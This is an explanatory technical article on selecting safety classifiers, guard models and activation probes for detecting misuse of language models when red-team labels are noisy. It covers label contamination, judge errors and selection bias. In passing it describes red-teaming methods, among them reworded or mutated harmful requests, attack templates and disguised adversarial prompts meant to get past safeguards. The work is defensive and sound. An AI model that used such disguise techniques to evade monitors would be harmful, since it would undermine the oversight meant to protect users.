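# Choosing safety classifiers and activation probes on noisy red-team data

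## What is being chosen, and on what data

A safety classifier is a program that labels requests to a large language model, or the model's answers, as harmful or benign. Companies run classifiers alongside their models because training a model to refuse does not stop every attacker who wants help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. When the classifier flags a request or an answer, the system may block the answer or send the conversation to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer.

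Small classifiers take little compute to train, so a developer can make hundreds of candidates, score them all on labelled examples and keep the one with the highest score. Many of those examples come from red teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker and try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Some of the labels in red-team data are wrong and many of the items are variants of one another, so the candidate with the highest score may not be the best classifier.

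### Guard models and activation probes

A guard model is a separate language model that labels the user's prompt, the main model's response or the two together according to a safety policy (*HaloGuard 1.0*, 2026). Some developers prompt an existing model to do this. Others fine-tune one, which means they continue its training on labelled examples. Meta built the first Llama Guard from Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion adjustable weights. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that WildGuard, a later guard model, was fine-tuned from a Mistral model of similar size on 48,783 prompts and 37,976 prompt-response pairs. Guard models commonly use two labels, but the one in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a third, "controversial", for text whose status depends on context or on whose policy applies.

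An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that takes the monitored language model's activations as input. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces for every token (a word or piece of a word). The model computes them anyway, so the only added computation is running the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its probes take less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to run the language-model classifiers used for comparison. Google has since deployed probes of this sort in Gemini.

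In the simplest probe, a text of *n* tokens with activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ gets the score

$$s = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the activations, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the scores, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, lie as close as possible to the labels (1 for harmful, 0 for benign). Closeness to the labels is all that training measures, whether or not the labels are right.

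Even for a probe this simple, the developer has to choose a layer and a pooling rule, which turns the scores of many tokens into one. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used activations from layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The formula above pools by taking a plain average, which works badly on long inputs. As Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a dangerous passage can be a tiny part of the text, so averaging dilutes its signal. They also tried taking the highest value of a moving average along the text. McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules, and trying each one at every layer of their model would already mean 480 candidates.

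The architecture can change too. An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns the weighting from the data:

$$s = b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\, v^\top x_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q^\top x_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp(q^\top x_i)}$$

Here *v* scores each token and *q* sets how much each token counts. Activation vectors in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 entries, so a mean-pooled linear probe on that model has 8,192 weights and this attention probe has twice as many. Other designs add a small neural network before pooling.

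Regularisation keeps training from fitting the examples too closely, for example by penalising large weights or stopping early. The random seed sets the starting weights, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce noticeably different classifiers. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 seeds. The last choice is the threshold, the score above which the detector raises a flag. For guard models, the developer instead picks a base model, a prompt and a training recipe. The wording of the prompt alone can shift the results a lot, as McKenzie and colleagues found when they tried four templates on each of six models.

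### Training, validation and test sets

Developers usually divide the labelled items into three sets. They fit each candidate on the training set, compare the candidates on the validation set, and measure the winner once on the test set, which they have not used for any earlier decision. They keep the sets separate because a candidate's score on data used to fit or choose it tends to overstate how well it will do on new data. Kramár and colleagues put each prompt in only one set. They also drew the test items from different kinds of data than the validation items, so that the final score would reflect some of the change in data between development and deployment.

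When labelled data are scarce, a fixed validation set wastes examples that could have gone into training. *k*-fold cross-validation is the usual remedy:

1. Divide the items into *k* parts of equal size, the folds.
2. Set one fold aside, train the candidate on the others and measure its error on the fold left out.
3. Repeat until every fold has been left out once.
4. Average the *k* errors, and compare candidates on that average.

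Every item is used for both training and validation, but never for both in the same run. Each run trains a new classifier, so the average score describes a recipe (the choice of layer, pooling and penalty) rather than a single classifier. After choosing a recipe, the developer normally uses it to train a final classifier on all the items. The test set is not used anywhere in this procedure.

McKenzie and colleagues chose their layer by five-fold cross-validation on the training data. They settled on layer 31 after one round and kept it, although layer 30 did better in the later run that they plotted.

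### Measures of error

A detector's false positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. On a set that is half harmful, the overall error rate is the average of the two, so it doesn't show which kind of error is more common. Of two detectors with 10% error, one might flag 2% of the benign items and miss 18% of the harmful ones, while the other flags 18% and misses 2%, and a company would have reason to treat them differently.

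False positives matter a lot because nearly all real traffic is benign. If 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, a detector with a 1% false positive rate raises about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 true ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set their threshold.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a candidate scores a random harmful item above a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient but somewhat misleading for this job, because it averages over all false positive rates, including those too high to be usable. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues, which detect "high-stakes" conversations rather than strictly harmful ones, reached a mean AUROC above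 0.91 on test data. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%.

Detection at a fixed low false positive rate is therefore closer to what a developer needs to know. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports this measure for a method in which Anthropic's Claude assesses each conversation it has just had. At a 1% false positive rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful. The remaining 22% may include some of the stronger classifier's mistakes.

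Detection at a single false positive rate is a noisy measure. With 1,000 benign validation items, the ten highest-scoring items set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, and a different ten would move it. Cunningham and colleagues judged the measure too noisy for comparing candidates, so they used AUROC restricted to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives more weight to the lower rates.

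### Where red-team data come from

The oldest method of collecting red-team data is to hire people. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly, and released the resulting 38,961 attacks. Each attack was a conversation, mostly of one to four turns, and workers did them in batches of five. About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks, so much of the dataset reflects their habits and favourite topics.

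Programs can turn a short list of requests into a long one. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of how reliably models refuse unsafe requests, includes 20 linguistic mutations, such as slang, misspelling and translation. *MAGIC* (2026) gives the benchmark's number of base requests as 440, so applying every mutation to each one yields 8,800 more items. Cunningham and colleagues made about 4,000 of their harmful test items by transforming a fixed set of dangerous biology questions. Kramár and colleagues applied a list of known attack templates to every harmful prompt in one of their evaluation sets.

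Multi-turn conversations need more work because the harmful intention may only show at the end. Kramár and colleagues generated some that begin innocently and escalate, and a matching set that seems about to escalate but never does. The second set is part of what they call hard negatives, which are benign items that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a historical breach happened. Without hard negatives, a detector could score well by flagging everything that mentions hacking.

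### Who decides what is harmful

Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts curate and label their short prompts. Ganguli and colleagues instead had the crowdworkers pick the more harmful of two responses at every turn. The researchers deliberately did not define "harmful", which they considered complex and subjective.

Language models now do much of the labelling. McKenzie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each item's stakes from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating, and then discarded items with middling ratings or low confidence. People who labelled a sample by hand agreed substantially with GPT-4o. This filtering produces cleaner labels, but presumably also an easier test than real traffic, which includes ambiguous cases.

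*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how such judgements come about, based on interviews with 22 people who build or reuse red-team datasets. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the findings mainly reflect academic practice. Ten of the 22 reused existing datasets and largely adopted their definitions of harm. One who did look closely removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used collection, because he disagreed with their labels. Another could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, since the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Model responses were also hard to judge, because a model may refuse in its first sentence and comply in its third, or give instructions for a bomb that would never work.

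Practitioners tend to turn to automatic judges when they have a lot of data. One interviewee had run a competition that produced more than two million interactions, far too many for people to review. Another complained that a language-model judge could score the same prompt differently between runs. Eight of the 22 interviewees reported some human checking, and most had no particular criterion for choosing the checkers. Interviewees also complained that two popular datasets contain near copies, with many prompts restating the same harmful action. Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single-turn prompts.

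Most of those interviewed saw red teaming as a search for failures and measured it by how often attacks succeed. Only two treated it as a classification problem with labels fixed in advance. The difference matters when the data is later used to choose a classifier, because whether an attack worked on a particular model is a separate question from whether the request is harmful, and the two are easy to confuse. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, counted 2,500 red-team prompts as harmful test items because each had triggered a response that an output classifier judged harmful. Labels can also become wrong when a malicious request is reworded to disguise it, since the new version may no longer be malicious. Kramár and colleagues saw this risk in their own generated attacks and had an automatic rater check that the model's response was harmful.

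### A running example

In an invented example, a developer has 2,000 validation items, 1,000 labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled benign. A program wrote them by rewording each of 100 source requests 20 times. Three candidates remain, listed here from simplest to most complex, each with its threshold already set. A candidate's measured error is the share of items on which its classification differs from the label.

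| Candidate | Type | Disagreements with the labels | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean-pooled linear probe | 240 of 2,000 | 12.0% |
| B | Attention probe | 216 of 2,000 | 10.8% |
| C | Fine-tuned guard model | 200 of 2,000 | 10.0% |

C has the lowest error, but it leads B by only 16 items, which is fewer than the number of rewordings made from a single source request. Nobody knows how many of the 2,000 labels are correct. C also costs by far the most of the three to run. Which one should the developer choose?

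## What wrong labels do to the ranking of candidates

Measured error counts disagreements with the labels, so if someone labelled a harmless request harmful, a candidate that lets it through counts as wrong and one that flags it counts as right. The effect on the ranking depends mostly on which labels are wrong. If the wrong labels fall at random, the best candidate still tends to rank first. If they are concentrated in certain kinds of item, or if the labeller makes the same mistakes as one of the candidates, a worse candidate can rank first no matter how large the validation set is.

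### Labels that are wrong at random

The contamination rates of the two labels are *a*, the share of items labelled harmful that are really benign, and *b*, the share of items labelled benign that are really harmful. We assume that the mislabelled items are a random draw from their true class, so the benign requests wrongly labelled harmful are neither easier nor harder to classify than other benign requests.

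AUROC compares an item labelled harmful with an item labelled benign. Either label may be wrong, which leaves four kinds of pair:

| True class of the item labelled harmful | True class of the item labelled benign | Share of pairs | Chance that the first item scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Benign | (1 − a)(1 − b) | true AUROC |
| Benign | Benign | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |
| Harmful | Harmful | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |
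| Benign | Harmful | ab | 1 − true AUROC |

Multiplying each share by its chance and adding up the results gives

$$\text{measured AUROC} = (1-a-b)\times\text{true AUROC} + \frac{a+b}{2}$$

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proved this relation and another of the same form for balanced error, which is the average of the false positive and false negative rates. The paper is about training on wrong labels, but both relations hold for any fixed classifier, so they also apply to choosing among finished candidates. Each candidate's expected score on the wrong labels is the same linear function of its true score, and that function is increasing as long as *a* + *b* is below 1. The expected order is therefore the true order, and the developer can find it without knowing *a* or *b*.

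In the running example, half of the items carry each label, so the measured error is the balanced error. If 5% of the labels on each side are wrong, measured error is 0.9 times the true error plus 5 percentage points:

| Candidate | Measured error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| B | 10.8% | 6.4% |
| C | 10.0% | 5.6% |

All three candidates have a much lower true error than their measured error, and C is still the best. Even a perfect detector would have a measured error of 5% on this set.

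Wrong labels shrink the measured gaps between candidates. C's true lead over B is 0.9 points but is measured as 0.8. Random variation in a measured gap falls with the square root of the number of items, so detecting a gap that has shrunk to 1 − *a* − *b* of its true size takes roughly 1/(1 − *a* − *b*)² times as many items. With 5% contamination on each side, that is 1.2 times as many, which hardly matters, but it rises to 2.8 times with 20% and more than six times with 30%. Menon and colleagues found the factor 1/(1 − *a* − *b*) in their bounds on how far a trained classifier can fall short of the best one, and *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) has the same factor in a bound for AUROC. Once *a* + *b* reaches 1, the "harmful" and "benign" sets are identical mixtures, so collecting more data does not help to rank the candidates.

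A contamination rate can be very different from a labeller's error rate, and *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) treats the two as separate models of noise. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a labeller gets 2% of each class wrong. The labeller marks 98 harmful requests and 198 benign ones as harmful. So *a*, the share of requests labelled harmful that are actually benign, is 198 out of 296, or 67%, while *b*, the share of those labelled benign that are actually harmful, is only 0.02%. If half the requests were harmful, the same labeller would produce a contamination rate of 2% in both groups. A developer who reads that "the labels are 98% accurate" therefore needs to know how common harmful items were in the data the labeller saw.

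### When false alarms count for more

Menon and colleagues showed that balanced error, which weights the two error rates equally, is the only weighted sum of them that guarantees the straight-line relation whatever the contamination rates are. With unequal weights, such as the tenfold weight that Kramár and colleagues gave to false alarms on ordinary traffic, even random label errors can reverse the order of the candidates.

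Suppose a developer compares detectors by weighted error, which is ten times the false positive rate plus the false negative rate, in percentage points. Detector D flags 1% of benign items and misses 20% of harmful ones, so its weighted error is 10 × 1 + 20 = 30. Detector E flags 2% and misses 8%, which gives 28, so E is better. Now suppose 5% of the items labelled benign are harmful and 5% of those labelled harmful are benign. D's measured false positive and false negative rates become 4.95% and 23.95%, and E's become 6.5% and 12.5%. The measured weighted errors are about 73 for D and 78 for E, so D appears better. The ranking reverses because E flags more of the harmful items mislabelled as benign, and these correct flags raise its measured false positive rate, which has ten times the weight of the false negative rate.

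Detection at a very low false positive rate is the extreme version of this. If a detector catches a share TPR of the harmful items (its true positive rate), then

$$\text{measured FPR} = (1-b)\times\text{FPR} + b\times\text{TPR}$$

Suppose 1% of the items labeled benign are actually harmful, and the developer wants a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a set of 10,000 such items, 100 are harmful, and the developer sets the threshold so that the detector flags only ten of them all. A good detector scores harmful items above almost everything else, so most of the ten will be harmful. The threshold is then so high that even a detector that separates the two classes perfectly can catch at most 10% of harmful items.

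Wrong labels can also reverse the ranking of candidates. Suppose that, at a true false positive rate of 0.1%, detector P catches 80% of harmful items and detector Q catches 40%. The developer sets their thresholds to meet a 0.1% limit on a supposedly benign set, which contains 9,900 benign items and 100 mislabelled harmful ones. At its correct threshold, P would flag about ten of the benign items and 80 of the harmful ones, giving a measured false positive rate of 0.9%, nine times the limit. The developer therefore has to use a much higher threshold, at which P might flag nine harmful items and one benign item, while Q flags ten harmful items and no benign ones. On a clean set of harmful items, the developer then measures a detection rate of 9% for P and 10% for Q, and keeps Q.

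Knowing *a* and *b* allows a correction in principle. Menon and colleagues give the formula, which for the false positive rate is

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{(1-a)(\text{measured FPR}-b)+b(\text{measured FNR}-a)}{1-a-b}$$

Using *b* to estimate P's true false positive rate is of little use at such low rates, because a small error in *b* changes the estimate a lot. If the developer uses 0.8% for *b* instead of 1%, the estimate rises from 0.10% to 0.26%.

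How much this matters depends on where the benign items come from. At the earlier rate of 100 harmful conversations in a million, unlabelled traffic has a *b* of 0.01%, and the harmful conversations add at most 0.01 points to the measured rate. Hard negatives are riskier, since an author who imitates an attack may write a real one. The mislabelled items that distort the measured rate are all among the highest-scoring ones, so a person can find many of them by reading those. In the example, P's 90 highest-scoring "benign" items include 80 of the 100 harmful ones. The developer has to do this for every candidate, though, as the HaloGuard case will show.

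### Errors that gather on hard items

So far we have assumed that the mislabelled items are a random draw. But labellers presumably get hard items wrong more often than easy ones, and the hard items are also where candidates differ. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies this kind of noise, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the item.

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, relabelled part of WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the guard model WildGuard. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the English training prompts, ran them on the rest, and picked prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students then labelled these prompts without seeing the original labels, spending about a minute on each. The final set has 1,275 prompts. About 70% of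 the selected prompts were adversarial, meaning they were worded to get a harmful request past a safeguard or to look like an attempt to do so.

The students' labels matched the original ones for 72.5% of the prompts. Another 15.2% went from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. These last two figures must be shares of all prompts, as a chart caption says, although the paper's text describes them as shares of the prompts originally labelled safe and harmful, respectively. If the text were right, the total disagreement would be between 12.3% and 15.2%, but it is 27.5%.

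This changes the contamination rates a lot because they are shares of each class. If the original labels were split evenly between the two classes, *b* would be about 30% and *a* about 25%. Even if those errors were random, the measured gap between two candidates would be less than half the true gap.

The researchers sought out difficult prompts, so 27.5% should not be read as the error rate of WildGuardMix as a whole. The new labels may also contain errors. On prompts that more than one student labelled, Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. There is some evidence that the new labels are better than the old ones. Ferrao and colleagues trained the same guard model on the same prompts with each set of labels and compared F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught. The new labels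 raised F1 from 0.800 to 0.811, a small improvement for so many changed labels.

For the choice of a classifier, the split by type of prompt is more worrying. Labels changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of adversarial prompts, against 7.0% of the others. These also seem to be shares of all prompts in each group, because weighting them by group size gives the overall 15.2%. When a labeller misses a disguised harmful prompt, a weak detector will often miss it too. The weak detector is then scored as correct because it agrees with the label, while a detector that catches the prompt is given a false positive. This is an inference from the figures, and Ferrao and colleagues did not measure it. If it is right, label errors of this kind penalise detectors for the ability that the developer is looking for.

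### Judges that share a candidate's mistakes

When a language model judges the items, it may make the same mistakes as one of the candidates. The two may have the same base model, or the developer may have trained the candidate on the judge's labels.

The running example shows how little it takes. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 labels are wrong, and that a candidate classifies *r* of those 100 items correctly. If it disagrees with *D* labels in total, then

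$$\text{true errors} = D + 100 - 2r$$

because *r* of its disagreements were correct and 100 − *r* of its agreements were mistakes. With random label errors, B and C would each be right on about 94 of the 100 items. But if C shares a base model with the judge, it might be right on only 80. C then really makes 140 errors (7.0%) and B makes 128 (6.4%), although C still has fewer disagreements. C's lead of 16 disagreements is worthless as soon as B is right on more than eight extra mislabelled items. A larger validation set from the same judge would repeat the bias and make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

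Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they compare two diagnostic tests against an imperfect reference test. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a simulation in which the estimated differences in the tests' accuracy were often only mildly biased. Strong bias appeared only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with those of the reference and the other test's errors were not. A developer is in that situation when comparing a probe with a guard model on labels from a model closely related to the guard model.

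*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives some idea of how often judges go wrong on adversarial material and how much their errors overlap. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, tried five attack methods on four open-weight models, and ran a judge called StrongREJECT on the outputs. People then rated 6,642 of the outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful.

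By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the flagged outputs were harmful and 5,205 were not, though the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped. With StrongREJECT's flags as labels, 78% of the "harmful" class would be mislabeled. This is an extreme case because one of the attack methods makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and each attempt can produce a false alarm.

The researchers also tested four other judges on a balanced set of harmful and harmless outputs. Three had overall accuracies of 54%, 59% and 51%, where guessing would give 50%. A different threshold would not have fixed this. On outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of one judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

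"Coin flip" understates how accurate judges are in general, because people rated only outputs that one judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. The measured accuracies apply to contested outputs. But those outputs determine the ranking when candidates are close, so the result is still a problem for anyone who uses such labels to choose a classifier.

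The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on the outputs that all the other judges had got wrong. Accuracies of 54%, 59% and 51% dropped to 17%, 30% and 23%. They would have stayed about the same if the judges' mistakes were unrelated, so the drop is evidence that the judges share mistakes. Some of it may be due to human error, since the human rater may be the one who is mistaken when every judge disagrees. The researchers reviewed 90 of the rating assignments and agreed with 95% of them, so human error is probably only part of the explanation. On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and still consistently wrong, so a majority vote among judges doesn't solve the problem. LlamaGuard-3, one of the four judges, is a guard model that a developer might have among the candidates.

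Human labels collected independently of the training labels are a better check. Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2025), in *PAM*, trained content filters on scores averaged over a panel of language-model judges. Testing the filters only on held-out items scored by the same panel would have favored a filter that reproduced the panel's mistakes. The team also built four human-annotated test sets, on which the scores from their probe-based filter agreed with the annotators' almost as well as the annotators agreed with one another (an average intraclass correlation of 0.624, against 0.630).

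### Correcting labels only where one's own model failed

A developer who distrusts the labels will naturally begin by rechecking the items that the favourite model got wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes how the developers of the guard model HaloGuard did this for 1,420 failures on English benchmarks. Reviewers compared each case with HaloGuard's constitution, the written policy from which the developers had generated the training data. They found 731 wrong labels, 648 genuine model errors and 41 cases too ambiguous to decide.

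Almost all the wrong labels were on benign items marked as harmful. The reviewers judged 77% of the model's apparent false negatives to be benign, including "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination". They judged only 3% of its apparent false positives to be mislabelled. After the corrections, the false negative rate of the smaller version of HaloGuard fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, and its F1 rose from 0.909 to 0.953.

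The individual corrections may well be right. The examples look harmless, and reviewers who simply wanted to defend the model would be unlikely to have upheld 97% of its false positives as genuine errors. But nobody reviewed the items on which the model and the benchmark agreed, so the corrections could raise the model's score and could not lower it. The model and the benchmark will both be wrong on some of those items, and correcting those labels would lower the score.

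*HaloGuard 1.0* nevertheless calls the corrected figures a "conservative lower bound" because the ambiguous cases still count as failures and the review did not reach every failure. Both lower the score, but leaving the agreements out of the review raises it by an unknown amount, so the corrected figures are neither a lower nor an upper bound.

The harm is greater when the developer then uses the corrected labels to compare candidates. In the earlier case, C repeats the judge's mistakes on 20 of the 100 mislabelled items and is right on the other 80. The developer reviews C's failures and corrects those 80 labels, but the other 20 stay wrong because C agrees with them. Suppose B is right on 76 of the 80 and 18 of the 20.

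| Candidate | Error on the original labels | Error after correction at C's failures only | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10.8% | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| C | 10.0% | 6.0% | 7.0% |

The corrections were all accurate and raised the share of correct labels from 95% to 99%, but they also widened C's lead from 0.8 to 1.2 points, even though B is the better detector. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives corrected figures only for its own two models, so its 0.953 can't be fairly compared with the uncorrected scores of rival guard models, whose apparent misses may include the same jokes.

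The review's results also depend on whose policy is the standard. HaloGuard learned from data that its developers generated from the constitution, and the reviewers applied the same constitution, so they will judge a benchmark with a stricter policy to be mislabelled. That is reasonable if a company wants to enforce HaloGuard's policy, but it doesn't help a company with a different one. The technical report attributes the 77% to annotators' tendency to label borderline cases as harmful. This is not a general rule about safety datasets, because in the prompts that Ferrao and colleagues selected, slightly more labels changed from safe to harmful than from harmful to safe.

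Researchers in laboratory medicine call this procedure discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an imperfect standard and retest only the cases where the two disagree. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) described it as the traditional remedy for errors in the standard. Statisticians have since turned against it. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased, and The Gray Sheet's *FDA diagnostics guidance* reports that the FDA discusses it among common inappropriate practices. When the reference is imperfect, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* prefers the terms "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" to terms that imply the truth is known.

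### Relabelling a random sample

The fair alternative is to choose items for relabelling without regard to whether any candidate agreed with the label. The developer draws a random sample of the items under each label and gives it to people who see neither the old label nor any candidate's output. The sample then includes agreements and disagreements in their natural proportions, so a correction can lower a candidate's score as easily as raise it.

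With 200 items from each label in the running example, a true contamination rate of 5% would show up as about ten wrong labels on each side. The estimated rate would typically fall between 2% and 8%, which is precise enough to tell whether label errors are shrinking the gaps by a tenth or by half. The 400 relabelled items alone are far too few to rank B and C, because a gap of 0.9 points amounts to fewer than four items.

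A weighted sample makes better use of the reviewers' time. The developer could relabel all 200 of C's disagreements and a random tenth of its 1,800 agreements, then count each of those 180 agreements ten times. If 20 of the 1,800 agreements had wrong labels, the sample would contain two of them on average, and the weighting would count those two as 20. The estimate is unbiased but noisy, and about one sample in eight would contain none of the wrong labels.

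If the developer only needs to rank B against C, relabeling the items on which they differ is enough. Where they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the item doesn't affect the difference between their error counts. If B and C share 150 of their disagreements with the labels, B has 66 others and C has 50, so the developer relabels 116 items instead of 2,000. Unlike HaloGuard's review, this selection ignores the original label and treats the two candidates alike. It shows which candidate makes fewer errors on the set, but estimating their error rates still requires a random sample that includes items on which they agree.

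No sampling method will resolve the items on which careful people disagree, and a kappa of 0.55 suggests that there are many of these among difficult prompts. The developer can keep them as a separate group and score the candidates twice, counting the disputed items first as harmful and then as benign. If B wins under one count and C under the other, the choice depends on the policy, and more labels won't help until somebody decides what the policy is.

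## Choosing the best score: cross-validation and optimism

Even if every label were correct, the winner's score could still be unreliable. A validation set is a sample, so each candidate's measured error depends partly on luck, and the candidate with the lowest measured error has usually had good luck. Its validation score therefore tends to overstate its performance on new data, and the size of this overstatement is called optimism. To separate optimism from the effects of wrong labels, the calculations below assume that every label is correct. They also assume that the items are independent, which red-team items usually are not.

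### What cross-validation estimates

Five-fold cross-validation estimates how well a recipe's classifiers perform on average across the training sets that the developer might have collected, not how well the deployed classifier performs. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2010) describes cross-validation as a way to estimate the risk of an algorithm, meaning any procedure that turns a dataset into a classifier.

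The deployed classifier can be better or worse than that average. If a recipe produces detectors with 8% to 12% error, depending on the seed, cross-validation will give an estimate of about 10%, but the developer may deploy one with an error close to 12%. The developer could discover this only by testing the finished classifier on separate items.

The average score is also usually a little pessimistic, because each of the five classifiers learns from only 80% of the items. In *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial for biomedical researchers, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) warn against the common mistake of treating the spread of the five fold scores as a margin of error. The folds are not independent experiments, because any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their items.

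### Why the lowest error is too low

With *n* independent items and a true error of *e*, the standard error of a measured error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

For 10% error and 2,000 items, the standard error is 0.67 percentage points. Suppose a developer has *K* equally good candidates and picks the one with the lowest measured error. The measured errors are roughly normally distributed around the same true value, so the lowest is on average *m*ₖ standard errors below it, where *m*ₖ is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 candidates, *m*ₖ is about 2.5, so the chosen candidate's measured error is on average about 1.7 percentage points below its true error.

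That would be right if the candidates' luck were unrelated, but all of them face the same items. A validation set with unusually easy items flatters every candidate. If the scores of any two candidates have correlation *r*, we can write each candidate's deviation from its true error as

$$\text{SE}\times\left(\sqrt{r}\,Z_0+\sqrt{1-r}\,Z_i\right)$$

where *Z*₀ is the luck that all candidates share and *Zᵢ* is candidate *i*'s own. Shared luck moves every score by the same amount, so it has no influence on which candidate wins, and it averages out to zero over many validation sets. Choosing the minimum exploits only the individual part, which gives

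$$\text{optimism}\approx\text{SE}\times m_K\times\sqrt{1-r}$$

| Candidates | *m*ₖ | Optimism if r = 0 | Optimism if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.7 points | 0.75 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.2 points | 1.0 points |

Optimism grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 100 to 1,000 candidates adds only half a point, even when the scores are unrelated. Making the validation set four times as large halves every figure in the last two columns.

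In the running example, with 150 shared disagreements, the scores of B and C have a correlation of about 0.7. If B and C were equally good, one would still lead by 16 or more items about one time in six.

C's lead looks even weaker if the developer tried more versions of C than of B. Suppose B was the only attention probe tried, while C was the best of 100 versions of the guard model, all equally good and with scores correlated at 0.8. If each version had a true error of 10.75%, we would expect the best of them to have a measured error of 10.0%. B's measured error of 10.8% needs no such correction, since B wasn't selected from a larger group, so C's lead shrinks from 0.8 points to about 0.05. A comparison between two types of detector is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer reports how many versions of each were tried. A hundred is a realistic number, as Kramár and colleagues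 trained each of their Gemini probes from that many seeds.

### An overstated score is not always a bad choice

If all 100 versions are equally good, the winner's score is too high, but choosing that version does no harm. The developer loses something only when a better version scored lower by chance.

A simple model shows how the two problems differ. Let the true errors of the 100 candidates vary normally with standard deviation *τ*, and let *σ* be the noise that is specific to each candidate, which is SE × √(1 − *r*), or 0.30 points in the example with *r* = 0.8. Then, on average,

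$$\text{optimism}=\frac{m_K\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}},\qquad \text{winner's true lead over the average candidate}=\frac{m_K\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

The truly best candidate leads the average one by *m*ₖ*τ*. All figures in the table are percentage points.

| Spread of true errors (τ) | Optimism | Winner's true lead | Best candidate's lead | Loss from choosing on noisy scores |
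|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 2.40 | 2.51 | 0.11 |

Optimism is greatest when the candidates are equally good. The loss peaks at about 0.23 points, when the true differences between candidates are slightly smaller than the noise. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error still beats picking at random in every row where the candidates differ.

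Choosing the candidate with the lowest measured error can favor worse candidates if their scores are noisier. Suppose a developer scores 50 probes on all 2,000 items, but scores 50 guard models on only 200 of them because guard models are expensive to run. Every probe has a true error of 10% and every guard model 11%. If scores are correlated at 0.8 within each type, the lowest measured error will be about 9.3% among the probes and 8.8% among the guard models. The developer will choose a guard model more than half the time, even though every guard model is a percentage point worse. With only one candidate of each type, the developer would choose the guard model about a third of the time, so in this case comparing more candidates makes the choice worse.

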